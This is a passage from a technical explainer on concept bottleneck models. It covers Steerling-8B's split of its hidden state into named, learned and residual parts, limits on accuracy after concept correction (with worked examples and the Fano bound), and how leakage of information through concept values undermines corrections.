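Debot and Marra then trained models with a penalty for differences between predictions made with and without the residual's information. On the digit task, the models with flexible label predictors kept their high accuracy without relying on the residual. Models with linear label predictors could be accurate or independent of the residual, but not both. Retraining with such a penalty is therefore a useful test of whether the concepts are sufficient, provided that the label predictor is flexible. If accuracy holds up, the concepts were sufficient, and if it falls, they probably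 lacked something.

Penalised training can also show that a model needs its residual less than its weights suggest. Debot and Marra trained a linear model on celebrity faces, with an incomplete set of concepts, to predict several attributes, including whether a person looks young. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" were on unnamed residual units. Adding the penalty moved the large weights to concepts such as grey hair and reduced the model's accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

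### Splitting a language model's hidden state into three parts

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the same kind of decomposition in a large language model, Steerling-8B. This 2026 model has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens (words or pieces of words). Like other language models, it computes a hidden state h for each position in the text. A final linear layer turns h into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely.

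Guide Labs placed a concept module just before that final layer. It splits h into three parts:

- The named part, k̂, comes from about 33,000 concepts with names and training labels. They range from broad topics such as politics to details such as ranked-choice ballot counting. The module estimates a probability kᵢ that each concept is present and multiplies it by a learned vector Kᵢ. The sum of these products is k̂.
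- The learned part, û, is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 further concepts that had no names or labels during training. Guide Labs calls them unknown or discovered concepts.
- The remainder, ε, is whatever is left over: ε = h − k̂ − û.

Guide Labs uses "residual" only for ε. But the learned concepts also carry unnamed information that bypasses the named concepts, so they belong to the second channel too.

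Because the final layer is linear, the logit of a token y splits into three terms without any approximation:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the list of weights for that token. If the terms are 1.0, 4.5 and 0.5, the logit is 6.0, and we know exactly how much each part added.

Training resembles the sequential fit. The learned part is trained to match what remains of h after subtracting the named part, which is computed from the concept labels. A penalty discourages correlation between the two parts, but only linear correlation, so some overlap can remain. Guide Labs also randomly switches off ε during training so that the model doesn't depend on it too heavily. Unlike in the hybrid post-hoc CBM, the rest of the network trains at the same time, so h keeps changing.

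Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* states that the module removes the direct path from the hidden state to the final layer. This describes the connections, but as long as the model keeps ε, the final layer receives exactly the same hidden state h as it would without the module. This is because ε is defined as the difference between h and the other two parts, so the three parts always add up to h. The concept module therefore accounts for a prediction without restricting what can influence it.

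Because of this identity, if someone lowered kᵢ for one concept and the model then recomputed ε, the output would stay the same because ε would absorb the change. To change the output, edits have to hold ε fixed or act elsewhere, as Guide Labs does when it suppresses concepts to prevent harmful outputs in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026).

### The "concept contribution" figure

Guide Labs summarises how much of the output comes from concepts with a metric called concept contribution:

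(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|),

averaged over predictions on held-out text. For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs reports 0.876. An earlier announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, put it at over 84%.

The value tends to rise with training computation. Guide Labs trained a series of smaller models, some of them diffusion models like Steerling-8B and others that predict text from left to right, and fitted a curve to each group. The diffusion curve predicted 0.919 for Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much computation as the largest models in the fit. The measured value was somewhat lower, but still close for such a large extrapolation. The fits were loose, accounting for 52% of the variation among diffusion models and 63% among the others.

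The numerator of concept contribution includes both the named and the learned concepts. In the example with terms of 1.0, 4.5 and 0.5, concept contribution is 0.92, but the named concepts supply only 17% of the logit. We therefore can't tell from a value of 0.876 whether the 33,000 named concepts play a large or small role.

Because concept contribution uses absolute values, it can be high even when the concepts cancel out. If the named part adds 5 to a logit, the learned part subtracts 5 and the remainder adds 1, concept contribution is 0.91 even though the remainder supplies the entire logit. The metric also counts amounts that raise the logits of all tokens equally, which don't affect the model's choice of words.

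In a test on models with about 1.5 billion parameters, Guide Labs compressed the table of vectors for the learned concepts to save memory, and concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. The named concepts were the same in both versions, and performance on language tasks barely changed. The metric therefore depends on the learned part and can fall even when the named set covers just as much.

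Raising the number of learned concepts per named concept from three to five improved neither concept contribution nor language performance, so Guide Labs kept three. The number of learned concepts was evidently not the limit at this scale, but the comparison doesn't show how many named concepts are missing.

Removing ε made a much larger difference. Models trained without it had a concept contribution of 1.0 by definition, but they predicted text worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy was about 0.31 without ε and 0.36 with it. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Training with about 130,000 concepts, most of them free to represent anything useful, did not make up for the missing remainder.

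In the Steerling-8B announcement, by contrast, removing ε from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible. The finished model was trained with the remainder, which was removed at random times so that the model could learn to work without it. The model was also larger and trained on far more text. Its remainder may have been more important for learning than for the final predictions. But both experiments left the learned concepts in place. Measuring how much the named set captures would require removing û as well as ε and testing what the model can still do.

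### Naming what the learned part contains

To correct a concept, a person must supply its true value, but a learned concept has no defined meaning when training ends. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) looks for meanings after training by listing the tokens whose logits each concept raises most. Some lists have an obvious theme, such as British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, typing errors or broken characters.

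The learned concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model's internal vectors, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones. A language model that judged the concepts' top tokens and labels rated both groups about equally clear, at 7 to 8 out of 10. These scores measure how easy a concept is to describe, but the description may still be inaccurate. For example, a concept that raises British spellings might also respond to British topics. Someone would have to check a learned concept against labelled text before treating it as a named concept with a true value.

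Marcou and colleagues describe a similar method for image models, the incremental residual CBM. It adds residual directions to capture information the concepts miss, then tries to match each direction to a concept people can understand.

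## Why correcting every concept still leaves errors

If the concepts leave out information about the label, correcting them can't add it. A fully corrected model therefore has an upper limit on its accuracy, which can be calculated with simple arithmetic from how often each label occurs with each combination of concepts.

### Deriving the limit

After a full correction, the label predictor in a strict CBM, meaning one with no second channel, receives only the true concept values, C. It therefore has to give the same answer for any two inputs that have the same value for every concept. If the inputs' labels differ, at least one of those answers is wrong.

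Call each combination of concept values a pattern. For a given pattern c, the best the label predictor can do is to answer with the label that is most common among inputs with that pattern. It is then right with probability max P(y|c), the largest of the label probabilities for that pattern. Averaging over all patterns gives the correction limit:

accuracy after full correction ≤ Σ P(c) × max P(y|c).

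The derivation assumes nothing about how the label predictor works, so the limit is the same for a linear layer, a deeper network, or a person who receives the list of concept values without the photograph. Guessing at random between labels doesn't help, because it sometimes picks a less common label over the most common one.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model reads the notes on 1,000 patients and predicts whether each has a certain infection. Its concepts are fever and cough.

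| Pattern | Patients | Infected | Best answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough (11) | 200 | 180 | Infected | 180 | 20 |
| Fever only (10) | 300 | 210 | Infected | 210 | 90 |
| Cough only (01) | 200 | 60 | Not infected | 140 | 60 |
| Neither (00) | 300 | 15 | Not infected | 285 | 15 |

The best answers are right for 815 patients, so the limit on accuracy is 81.5%. Suppose a black-box model given the same notes reaches 88% accuracy. With chance at 50%, the completeness score is (81.5 − 50) / (88 − 50), or 0.83. The corrected model makes at least 185 errors and the black box makes 120, so the black box is right for at least 65 patients whom the corrected model gets wrong.

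With two labels, we can calculate the limit without a trained map g. If we code the label as +1 or −1, its averages within the patterns here are 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.9. The mean of their absolute values over all patients is 0.63, so the limit is ½ + ½ × 0.63 = 0.815. The limit is high when most patterns have a clear majority label. Feng and colleagues proved this formula for a single yes-or-no concept, using a model's output as the label, and the same algebra works for several concepts.

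Knowing whether a patient has a cough makes no difference to the limit. Someone who knows only whether a patient has a fever would answer "infected" for the first two rows and "not infected" for the others, and would also be right 815 times. Adding a concept can't lower the limit, but raises it only if the best answer changes for some cases. Suppose the notes also show who had a recent vaccination, which can cause a fever. If 80 of the 300 patients with only a fever were recently vaccinated, and 70 of those 80 are not infected, the best answer for the 80 becomes "not infected" and the limit rises to 87.5%.

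The limit also depends on the population. In a clinic where every patient has a fever and no cough, the limit for the same two concepts would be only 70%.

### The Fano bound

Information theory provides a related bound, which starts from H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows every concept. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe Fano's inequality as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving that no algorithm can beat a certain level, and arguably still the most versatile. In words, if the concepts leave a lot of uncertainty about the label, then any prediction made from them must often be wrong. In symbols,

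h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(Y|C),

where e is the error rate, K is the number of possible labels, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong.

The short proof in *Quantum information theory* splits H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known, into two parts. Someone who knows the concepts also knows the model's answer, but not whether it is wrong. Finding that out provides at most h(e) bits. If the answer is wrong, which happens with probability e, finding out which of the other K − 1 labels is right provides at most log₂(K − 1) more bits. Together these determine the label, so H(Y|C) is at most h(e) + e log₂(K − 1).

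In the infection example, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits for patients with both symptoms, 0.88 for patients with only one and 0.29 for patients with neither. The average across all patients is about 0.62 bits. With two labels, the second term of the inequality is zero, so h(e) must be at least 0.62, which means the error rate is at least about 15.4%.

The true minimum is 18.5%. The Fano bound is lower because it uses only the average uncertainty. If 15.4% of the patients in every pattern had the less common label, the average would also be 0.62 bits, and an error rate of 15.4% would be possible. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which estimates how well any model could predict emotion labels, avoids this problem by applying the bound to each case before averaging. With two labels, this gives the exact minimum for each of the four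 patterns: 10%, 30%, 30% and 5%, which average 18.5%.

The bound is more useful when there are many labels and too many patterns to count. For K equally common labels, Scarlett and Cevher give a simpler version, which in bits is

e ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ K,

where I is the information that the prediction carries about the label. A prediction computed from the concepts can't carry more information than the concepts do, a rule known as the data processing inequality. Telling 200 equally common species apart takes 7.64 bits. If the concepts supply 5, at least 21% of the answers will be wrong. With two labels, this simpler version never gives a value above zero, so it is useless for the infection example.

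### Missing concepts and uncertain labels

Missing concepts don't account for all of the remaining error, because H(Y|C) also includes the uncertainty that remains even with the full input. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a concept set incomplete whenever H(Y|C) is above zero. By that definition, a set can be incomplete merely because the labels are partly random, which isn't possible if incompleteness is defined as I(Y;X|C) > 0.

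A second channel from the input can recover only information that the input contains. In the infection example, the black box shows that at least 6.5 of the 18.5 percentage points are recoverable from the notes. The other 12 could be due to chance, facts missing from the notes, or weaknesses of the black box.

### Robots with a known rule

Researchers seldom know the true probability of each label for each pattern. So that they would know these probabilities, Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of two types of fictional robots, Glorps and Drents, adapted from psychology research on how explanations help people discover concepts. The 7,680 different robots vary in nine body parts, each with two basic forms, such as a round or square head. Feet are either pointy or flat, and each form has five visibly different subtypes.

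A points system determines the type:

- A closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae and triangular ears add 6 points each.
- Pointy feet add 8.
- Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2.

Robots with more than 16.5 points are usually Glorps and the rest are usually Drents. The label is noticeably random only for the 8% of robots within half a point of the threshold, which get the expected label 89% of the time. A model with information about every part would label 99% of robots correctly.

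The training sample contained only six of the ten kinds of foot, while the test robots had all ten in equal numbers. Skirzyński and colleagues compared several concept sets. One contained seven concepts from the rule, including whether the feet are pointy or flat, but left out elbows. Another imitated what annotators might list after looking at the training sample, so it replaced the single foot concept with six, one for each kind of foot in the sample, making twelve concepts.

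They then trained a standard CBM on each set and replaced its predicted concepts with the true values. The limits in the last column come from applying the formula above to the published rule.

| Concept set | Before correction | Up to one concept | Up to three | All concepts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| From the sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% | 86.8% |

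A black-box network reached about 88% accuracy. The corrected CBM beat it by about four points when it used the rule's own concepts, but remained about two points behind when it used the concepts from the sample, even though corrections had raised its accuracy by eight points. In both cases, the corrected CBM was within about a point of the limit, so a better label predictor could have added very little.

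With the concepts from the sample, most of the errors left after full correction were on robots with kinds of feet that hadn't appeared in training. These robots made up 40% of the test set, and the CBM was right on 77% of them, compared with 92% of the other robots. With the rule's own concepts, the figures were 91% and 93%.

The points system explains the difference. A robot without knees that has two of the five parts worth 6 points scores 20 if its feet are pointy, or 18 if it also has elbows, and is almost certainly a Glorp. If its feet are flat, it scores at most 12 and is almost certainly a Drent. But if the feet are of an unfamiliar kind, all six foot concepts are false whether the feet are pointy or flat. The two robots then have the same concept pattern, so any answer is right only half the time. Across all patterns, accuracy on robots with unfamiliar feet cannot exceed 77.4%, which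 is almost exactly what Skirzyński and colleagues measured.

No test on the training robots could have revealed this problem. Every foot in that sample matches one of the six concepts, so the two concept sets determine the label equally well and both have a limit of about 93%. The limits differ only when the data includes new kinds of foot.

The limit of 93% for the rule's own concepts is mostly due to elbows. A robot with pointy feet, knees and two of the 6-point parts is probably a Glorp if it has no elbows (17 points) and almost certainly a Drent if it has them (15 points). The concepts don't distinguish these two cases, so the best answer is right only 55% of the time. About 16% of robots have a pattern as ambiguous as this.

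### How corrections can beat the black box

With corrected concepts, a model limited to seven concepts can beat a network that uses the whole picture, because the corrections add information that the model couldn't get from the picture. The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, too small for the detectors to recognise knees, so their knee predictions were no better than chance. By the same arithmetic as before, a model that couldn't detect knees or elbows but recognised every other part perfectly would have a limit of 91.3%. The corrected CBM reached 92.0%.

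This advantage depends on the label predictor using the concept. In another test, Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on knees to be zero or positive. The true effect is negative, so the weight became zero. The constrained model was more accurate before correction because it no longer relied on a useless detector, but correcting the knees concept could no longer change its predictions. Correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model, and left it less accurate than that model.

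The limit also assumes that every correction is right. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who identifies each concept correctly 80% of the time. With the rule's own concepts, correcting at most one concept per robot raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, but correcting all of them raised it only to 86.0%. Most of the detectors were probably more reliable than this expert, in which case replacing all their outputs would have introduced new mistakes.

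A language model that was also right about 80% of the time did worse, and accuracy was slightly lower with its corrections than without them. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it was right only half the time. When the researchers gave it the expert's answers for knees alone, accuracy with up to one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. Average accuracy across concepts therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful someone's corrections will be.

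A corrected model can also fall short of its limit, so errors that remain after every concept is corrected don't prove that a concept is missing. In a second version of the task, the label depended only on the mouth, feet and knees, and all the robots had one of the six familiar kinds of foot. Both concept sets then determine the label almost perfectly, so the limit is close to 100%. The corrected CBM reached 97.3% with the rule's own concepts and 94.1% with those from the sample. One likely cause is that the procedure corrected only robots whose answer seemed reasonably likely to change. Another is that four of the six kinds of foot each made up just 0.5% of the training sample, or about 19 robots, so the label predictor had few examples to learn from.

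### Estimating the limit on real data

When the rule is unknown, researchers have to estimate the limit from examples. Like the completeness score, the estimate is too high on the examples used for fitting and often too low on new ones. Counting the labels for each pattern, as in the infection table, can greatly overstate the limit. Suppose the label is a coin flip and each pattern occurs three times. The true limit is 50%, but the more common label in three flips accounts for 75% of them on average, so the estimate is 75%. If every pattern occurs only once, the estimate is 100%.

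Skirzyński and colleagues also tested fully corrected CBMs on two real datasets. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images with seven concepts marked by clinicians, full correction raised a CBM's accuracy at predicting melanoma from 69.0% to 83.8%, so about one answer in six was still wrong. On photographs of 25 bird species from CUB, with the annotators' original marks for all 312 attributes, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. With 312 marks per photograph, almost every photograph probably has its own pattern, so counting would put the limit near 100%, but the true limit could be anywhere between 70.6% and that figure. The bird result comes from a single training run on about 1,400 photographs. For either dataset, we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from missing concepts and how much from noisy marks or an imperfect label predictor.

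### Incomplete sets of bird and animal concepts

The reduced CUB and AwA2 sets are easier to analyse because all images of a species share the same concept values. If every species had the same number of images, the limit on accuracy would be the number of distinct patterns of concept values divided by the number of species.

Marcou and colleagues trained a linear label predictor on the true concept values and compared it with a black-box model and a strict CBM that passes on only 0s and 1s.

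| | Reduced CUB | Reduced AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Species or kinds of animal | 200 | 50 |
| Concepts | 22 | 9 |
| Strict CBM before correction | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Linear predictor on true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Black box | 64.8% | 92.5% |

A linear predictor should lose little accuracy here, because scoring each species by how closely its concept list matches the input is a linear calculation, and it always finds the right list. The true limits may still be slightly higher than the accuracies in the table, because training doesn't always find the best weights.

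Both concept sets are incomplete, but the bird set limits correction much less. Correcting the bird concepts could raise a strict CBM's accuracy from 48% to about 85%, far above the black box. Correcting the animal concepts could raise it only from 68% to about 76%, 16 points below the black box. The animal detectors were already close to perfect, with an average area under the ROC curve of 99.1%, so most of the errors came from the missing concepts.

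The completeness scores reflect this difference. With chance at 0.5% for birds and 2% for animals, they are

(84.9 − 0.5) / (64.8 − 0.5) ≈ 1.31 for the reduced CUB, and

(76.2 − 2) / (92.5 − 2) ≈ 0.82 for the reduced AwA2.

The bird score is above 1 because the reference network in Yeh and colleagues' formula was less accurate than the predictor that had only the true concepts. The reference network had only 4,796 training photographs, about 24 per species. Its design also limited its accuracy. Marcou and colleagues gave each black box a hidden layer with 20 more units than there were concepts, which meant 42 units for the reduced CUB and 132 for the full CUB. The 132-unit network reached 68.6% accuracy on the same photographs. Using it as the reference would lower the score to 1.24 without any change in the concepts.

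The species-wide concept values also give the linear predictor an advantage because they include features that some photographs don't show. The corrections therefore add information that isn't in the picture, as they did with the robots' knees.

A score of 1.31 therefore shows only that identifying a species from the 22 bird concepts is easier than learning to recognise it from the available photographs. It doesn't mean the concepts are complete, because about 15% of answers were still wrong with every concept at its true value.

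### When the limit does not apply

The limit assumes that the label predictor receives only the true concept values, and leakage breaks this assumption. If the value for "striped wing" also carries information about throat colour, the model's accuracy may exceed the limit until someone corrects that value. This is one way correct values can make a model less accurate, as Skirzyński and colleagues found for models with machine-made concept sets.

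In some models, leaked information remains after a correction. Espinosa Zarlenga describes models that represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single value. Correcting a concept replaces the list for "absent" with the list for "present", but both lists depend on the image and can carry other information about it. The label predictor still receives more information than C, even when every concept has been corrected.

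A model can also be designed with a second channel, which gives the label predictor a residual R along with the concepts. The limit on accuracy is then the average of max P(y|c,r), which can't be lower than the limit with the concepts alone. Marcou and colleagues' residual model reached more than 90% on the reduced CUB after full correction, compared with 84.9% for the linear predictor that had only the true concepts. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee better results. On the robots with unfamiliar feet, three other architectures that pass on extra information from the image failed to make up for the missing foot concept.

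Finally, a person can get around the limit by entering a false value. Espinosa Zarlenga defines an intervention as setting a concept to any value, true or false. Suppose a doctor knows from a laboratory test that a patient with a fever and no cough is not infected. She can enter "no fever", and the model will predict "not infected". If she did this whenever the model was wrong, its accuracy would be 100%, but only because she already knew the answers. Some of the recorded concept values would also be false.

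With many labels, even this may not work. Suppose two kinds of animal have the same nine concept values and the label predictor always predicts one of them for that pattern. A person can get the other label only if a different pattern produces it, and there may be none.

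## The case for a strict bottleneck

Some researchers argue that a CBM should let no extra information past its concepts, even when the concept set is incomplete. They want each concept's value to carry only that concept, because otherwise a person who changes the value can't know what she has changed. This can make the model less accurate. With the nine concepts of the reduced AwA2, for example, even a fully corrected strict CBM is far less accurate than a black box. These researchers prefer a visible loss of accuracy to reasoning that nobody can inspect.

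Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, split this requirement into two parts. A concept's representation should contain all the information about that concept, and no other information. Ordinary CBM training enforces only the first part. In the worst case, one concept's representation could encode the entire image and still predict the concept perfectly.

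### How a probability can encode the label

Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these two concepts don't distinguish them. But a detector could give cats a slightly higher probability for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse. This example comes from *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), but the numbers below are invented. The label predictor computes 100 × (fur − tail) and outputs "cat" if the result is positive.

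| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, no correction | 0.98 | 0.96 | +2 | Cat (88%) |
| Dog, no correction | 0.96 | 0.98 | −2 | Dog (88%) |
| Dog, fur corrected | 1 | 0.98 | +2 | Cat (88%) |
| Either, both corrected | 1 | 1 | 0 | Undecided (50%) |

Before any correction, the model is right about every animal, and every concept rounds to its true value. When a user confirms that the dog has fur, the answer changes from right to wrong. The new value is true, but the old one also contained information about the species, and the correction erased it. Verghese and colleagues call this intervention harm. They worry most about partial corrections, like the one in the third row, because users of a model with hundreds of concepts will rarely check them all.

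Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of leakage in terms of mutual information. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept and Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it.

- Task leakage means that the representation carries more information about the label than the true value does: I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y). In the example, the true value for fur is always 1 and provides no information about the species. If cats and dogs are equally common, the predicted value provides a full bit.
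- Inter-concept leakage means that it carries more information about another concept than the true value does: I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). If the set also included "retractable claws", which only the cats have, the predicted value for fur would reveal the claws as well.

A third measure, used in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), treats all the concepts together. It is I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information about the label that the predicted concept values add beyond what the true values give. The detector computes its predictions from the image, so this amount can't exceed I(Y;X|C), the information about the label that is in the image but missing from the concept set. If the set is complete, leakage by this measure is therefore zero, although the predicted value for one concept may still carry information about another.

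### Why missing concepts create pressure to leak

Joint training rewards the cat-and-dog code. With the usual logarithmic loss, outputs of 0.98 and 0.96 instead of 1 add about 0.06 to the concept error, while the label error falls from 0.69 to 0.13. Raising λ, the weight on concept error, penalizes the code more but in principle can't eliminate it, because the detector could output 0.998 and 0.996, which would add only a tenth as much concept error, and the label predictor could multiply the difference by 1,000 instead of 100. If "retractable claws" were in the concept set, the concepts would determine the label, and the code would reduce the label error very little.

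The argument against leakage goes back to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). The paper showed that leakage occurs even when the detector is trained without the task labels, whereas earlier work had blamed joint training. Its detector learned two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The true concept values were always 0, so they could not help tell odd digits from even ones. A second network that received only the detector's probabilities told them apart with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between having the concept and lacking it, so it preserves some differences between images.

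In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues removed a concept that the label depended on. Each example had three independent coordinates, and the label was 1 if at least two were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of only the first two. Those signs determine the label when they agree. When they differ, the label depends entirely on the third sign, so the correction limit is 75%. Jointly trained CBMs with λ of 0.1 or less were more than 90% accurate. Each of their two concept values predicted the missing sign with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75.

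With all three concepts in the set, each value still predicted the other two signs at about 0.65, so completing the set reduced the leakage but didn't eliminate it. An extra unnamed unit, meant to absorb the missing concept, didn't reliably do so.

### Passing on only zeros and ones

The simplest remedy is a hard CBM, in which the label predictor receives only 0s and 1s and learns from true concept values. Cats and dogs are both represented as (1, 1), so the label predictor cannot learn a code. Havasi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of hard CBMs to an incomplete concept set and to detectors that predict each concept separately.

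The second cause matters even when the set is complete. Suppose a blurred photograph shows either a furry animal or a scaly one, with equal probability. A detector that treats the concepts separately gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model samples 0s and 1s from these probabilities, half of the samples describe an animal with both fur and scales or with neither. An autoregressive detector predicts the concepts in sequence, conditioning each on the earlier ones. After sampling "fur", it gives "scales" a probability near zero.

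Corrections need an extra step, because a user may correct a concept that comes late in the sequence. The model samples the uncorrected concepts as usual, then weights each sample by how probable the corrected value is given the concepts before it. If the user enters "scales", samples with fur get almost no weight, so the correction also lowers the predicted probability of fur.

Havasi and colleagues tested this on the full set of 112 bird concepts:

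| Model | All concepts right at once | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

In the third row, the model named most species correctly but almost never got every concept right. This suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because a label predictor can tolerate a few wrong concepts out of 112. The effect of corrections is better evidence. As true values replaced predicted ones, the accuracy of the sequential and joint soft models fell quickly, while the hard models and the independent soft model improved. The fall isn't inevitable, since Koh and colleagues' joint bird models had improved with correction.

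The autoregressive model did best under correction, and its accuracy before correction was within one point of the best soft model's. It took about five times as long to train as a soft model. Its two accuracies are suspiciously close. All photographs of a species share one list of concept values, so the detector may recognise the species and then output its list. A correct "striped wing" might then reflect the species rather than the wing in the photograph, and there is no way to tell which from a value of 0 or 1.

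Hard values also don't limit how much information a long list of concepts can carry. Mahinpei and colleagues defined 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts by random boundaries. A model could tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time using the hard values of these concepts, and 92% of the time using the soft values. Good accuracy from hard concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are relevant, although the hard result isn't leakage in the strict sense, because the values are true.

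### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues' Minimal CBM keeps continuous values but penalises I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that concept j's representation Zⱼ carries about the image beyond the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to a fixed target of +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training minimises

label error + β × concept error + γ × (squared distance from the target).

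All furry animals should therefore get the same value for fur. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. This noise would hide a tiny gap between cats and dogs, and a label predictor with larger weights would amplify both. Corrections become simpler too, because "present" has a defined value, +3, and nobody has to pick a percentile of the training scores.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept set and measured how much information about them remained in the model's representation. The leakage figures are the share of uncertainty about those properties that the representation removes, beyond what the true concepts reveal. "Minimal" is the version with the highest penalty.

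| Images | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, Minimal | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (solids in a room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the strict position. An ordinary CBM predicted an object's shape almost perfectly from concepts that contain little information about shape. Anyone who trusted its concept values as an explanation would have been badly misled, and the high accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Almudévar and colleagues write that the loss of accuracy in their own model "should not be viewed negatively", because concept accuracy barely changed and the predictions relied less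 on other information.

On CIFAR-10, however, the penalty removed almost none of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it remains difficult when images vary a lot. A developer would also struggle to notice the failure, because measuring leakage this way requires labels for the properties that the concept set leaves out. The researchers suggest substitutes that need only the concept labels, such as checking whether two representations are more strongly correlated than the concepts they stand for.

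The tests on everyday images, birds and animals also included concept corrections. Ordinary CBMs sometimes made more errors as users corrected more concepts. Minimal CBMs with low or medium penalties did best when users corrected only some of the concepts, and a higher penalty helped more as users corrected more of them. All methods performed about equally on the animals, where every model leaked little.

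Their results for autoregressive models can be reconciled with those of Havasi and colleagues, even though the internal representation of such a model leaked as much as an ordinary CBM's on MPI3D (28.2%). The model's accuracy was only 24.2%, because rounding kept the extra information from reaching the label predictor. For someone correcting concepts, the information that reaches the label predictor matters more than what the detector holds internally.

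### Do leakage scores predict how corrections will work?

Parisini and colleagues defined a score for each of the two forms of leakage. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the true concept does, averaged over concepts. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is how much more information two predicted concepts carry about each other than the true concepts do, averaged over pairs. Hard CBMs score near zero on both.

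In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, models with higher leakage scores tended to respond worse to correction. Because both scores are averages, they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting the effect of a single correction. They can also distinguish between models that are equally accurate but leak different amounts.

A low score can be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four designs on their robot task. A standard CBM had a CTL of 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations had about twice that. An energy-based design had a CTL of only 0.002, but that is because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

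*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that should expose such a bypass. It gives each training image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image and retrains the model. The concept labels then provide no information about the image or its class, so a model that still classifies well must be using something else. A second test checks whether accuracy drops when true concept values replace the model's predicted ones. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while label-free CBMs, which don't need human concept labels, leaked strongly.

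### Whether the detector uses the right evidence

A concept's score can encode only that concept and still depend on the wrong part of the image. In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked the parts of a hummingbird that several concepts described. The scores for some of those concepts went up, and the CBM still classified the species correctly.

They propose examining how the detector's filters, the units that respond to visual patterns, support each concept. They sort the filters into 16 groups with similar activity and compute two numbers between 0 and 1. Group coherence is high if the filters in a group mainly track the same concept. Concept coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that belong to its main group. The integrity score is the square root of the product of coherence and coverage, so it is high only if both numbers are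 high.

On the bird images, a standard CBM scored 0.50. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers, was slightly more accurate on both concepts and species but scored 0.36. Adding a training penalty that encourages well-separated groups raised the standard CBM's score to 0.62 without reducing species accuracy. When Huang and colleagues masked the background of the animal photographs, the penalised model's accuracy fell by 29%, compared with 40% for the standard CBM and 52% for the embedding model.

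The link to corrections is weaker. The penalised model gained more from true concept values than the embedding model did, but no more than the standard CBM, which had a lower integrity score. Each result comes from a single training run, and the score depends heavily on the number of groups, falling from 0.69 with eight groups to 0.38 with 64. Huang and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't guarantee that a concept relies on the intended visual evidence.

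### The objection from accuracy

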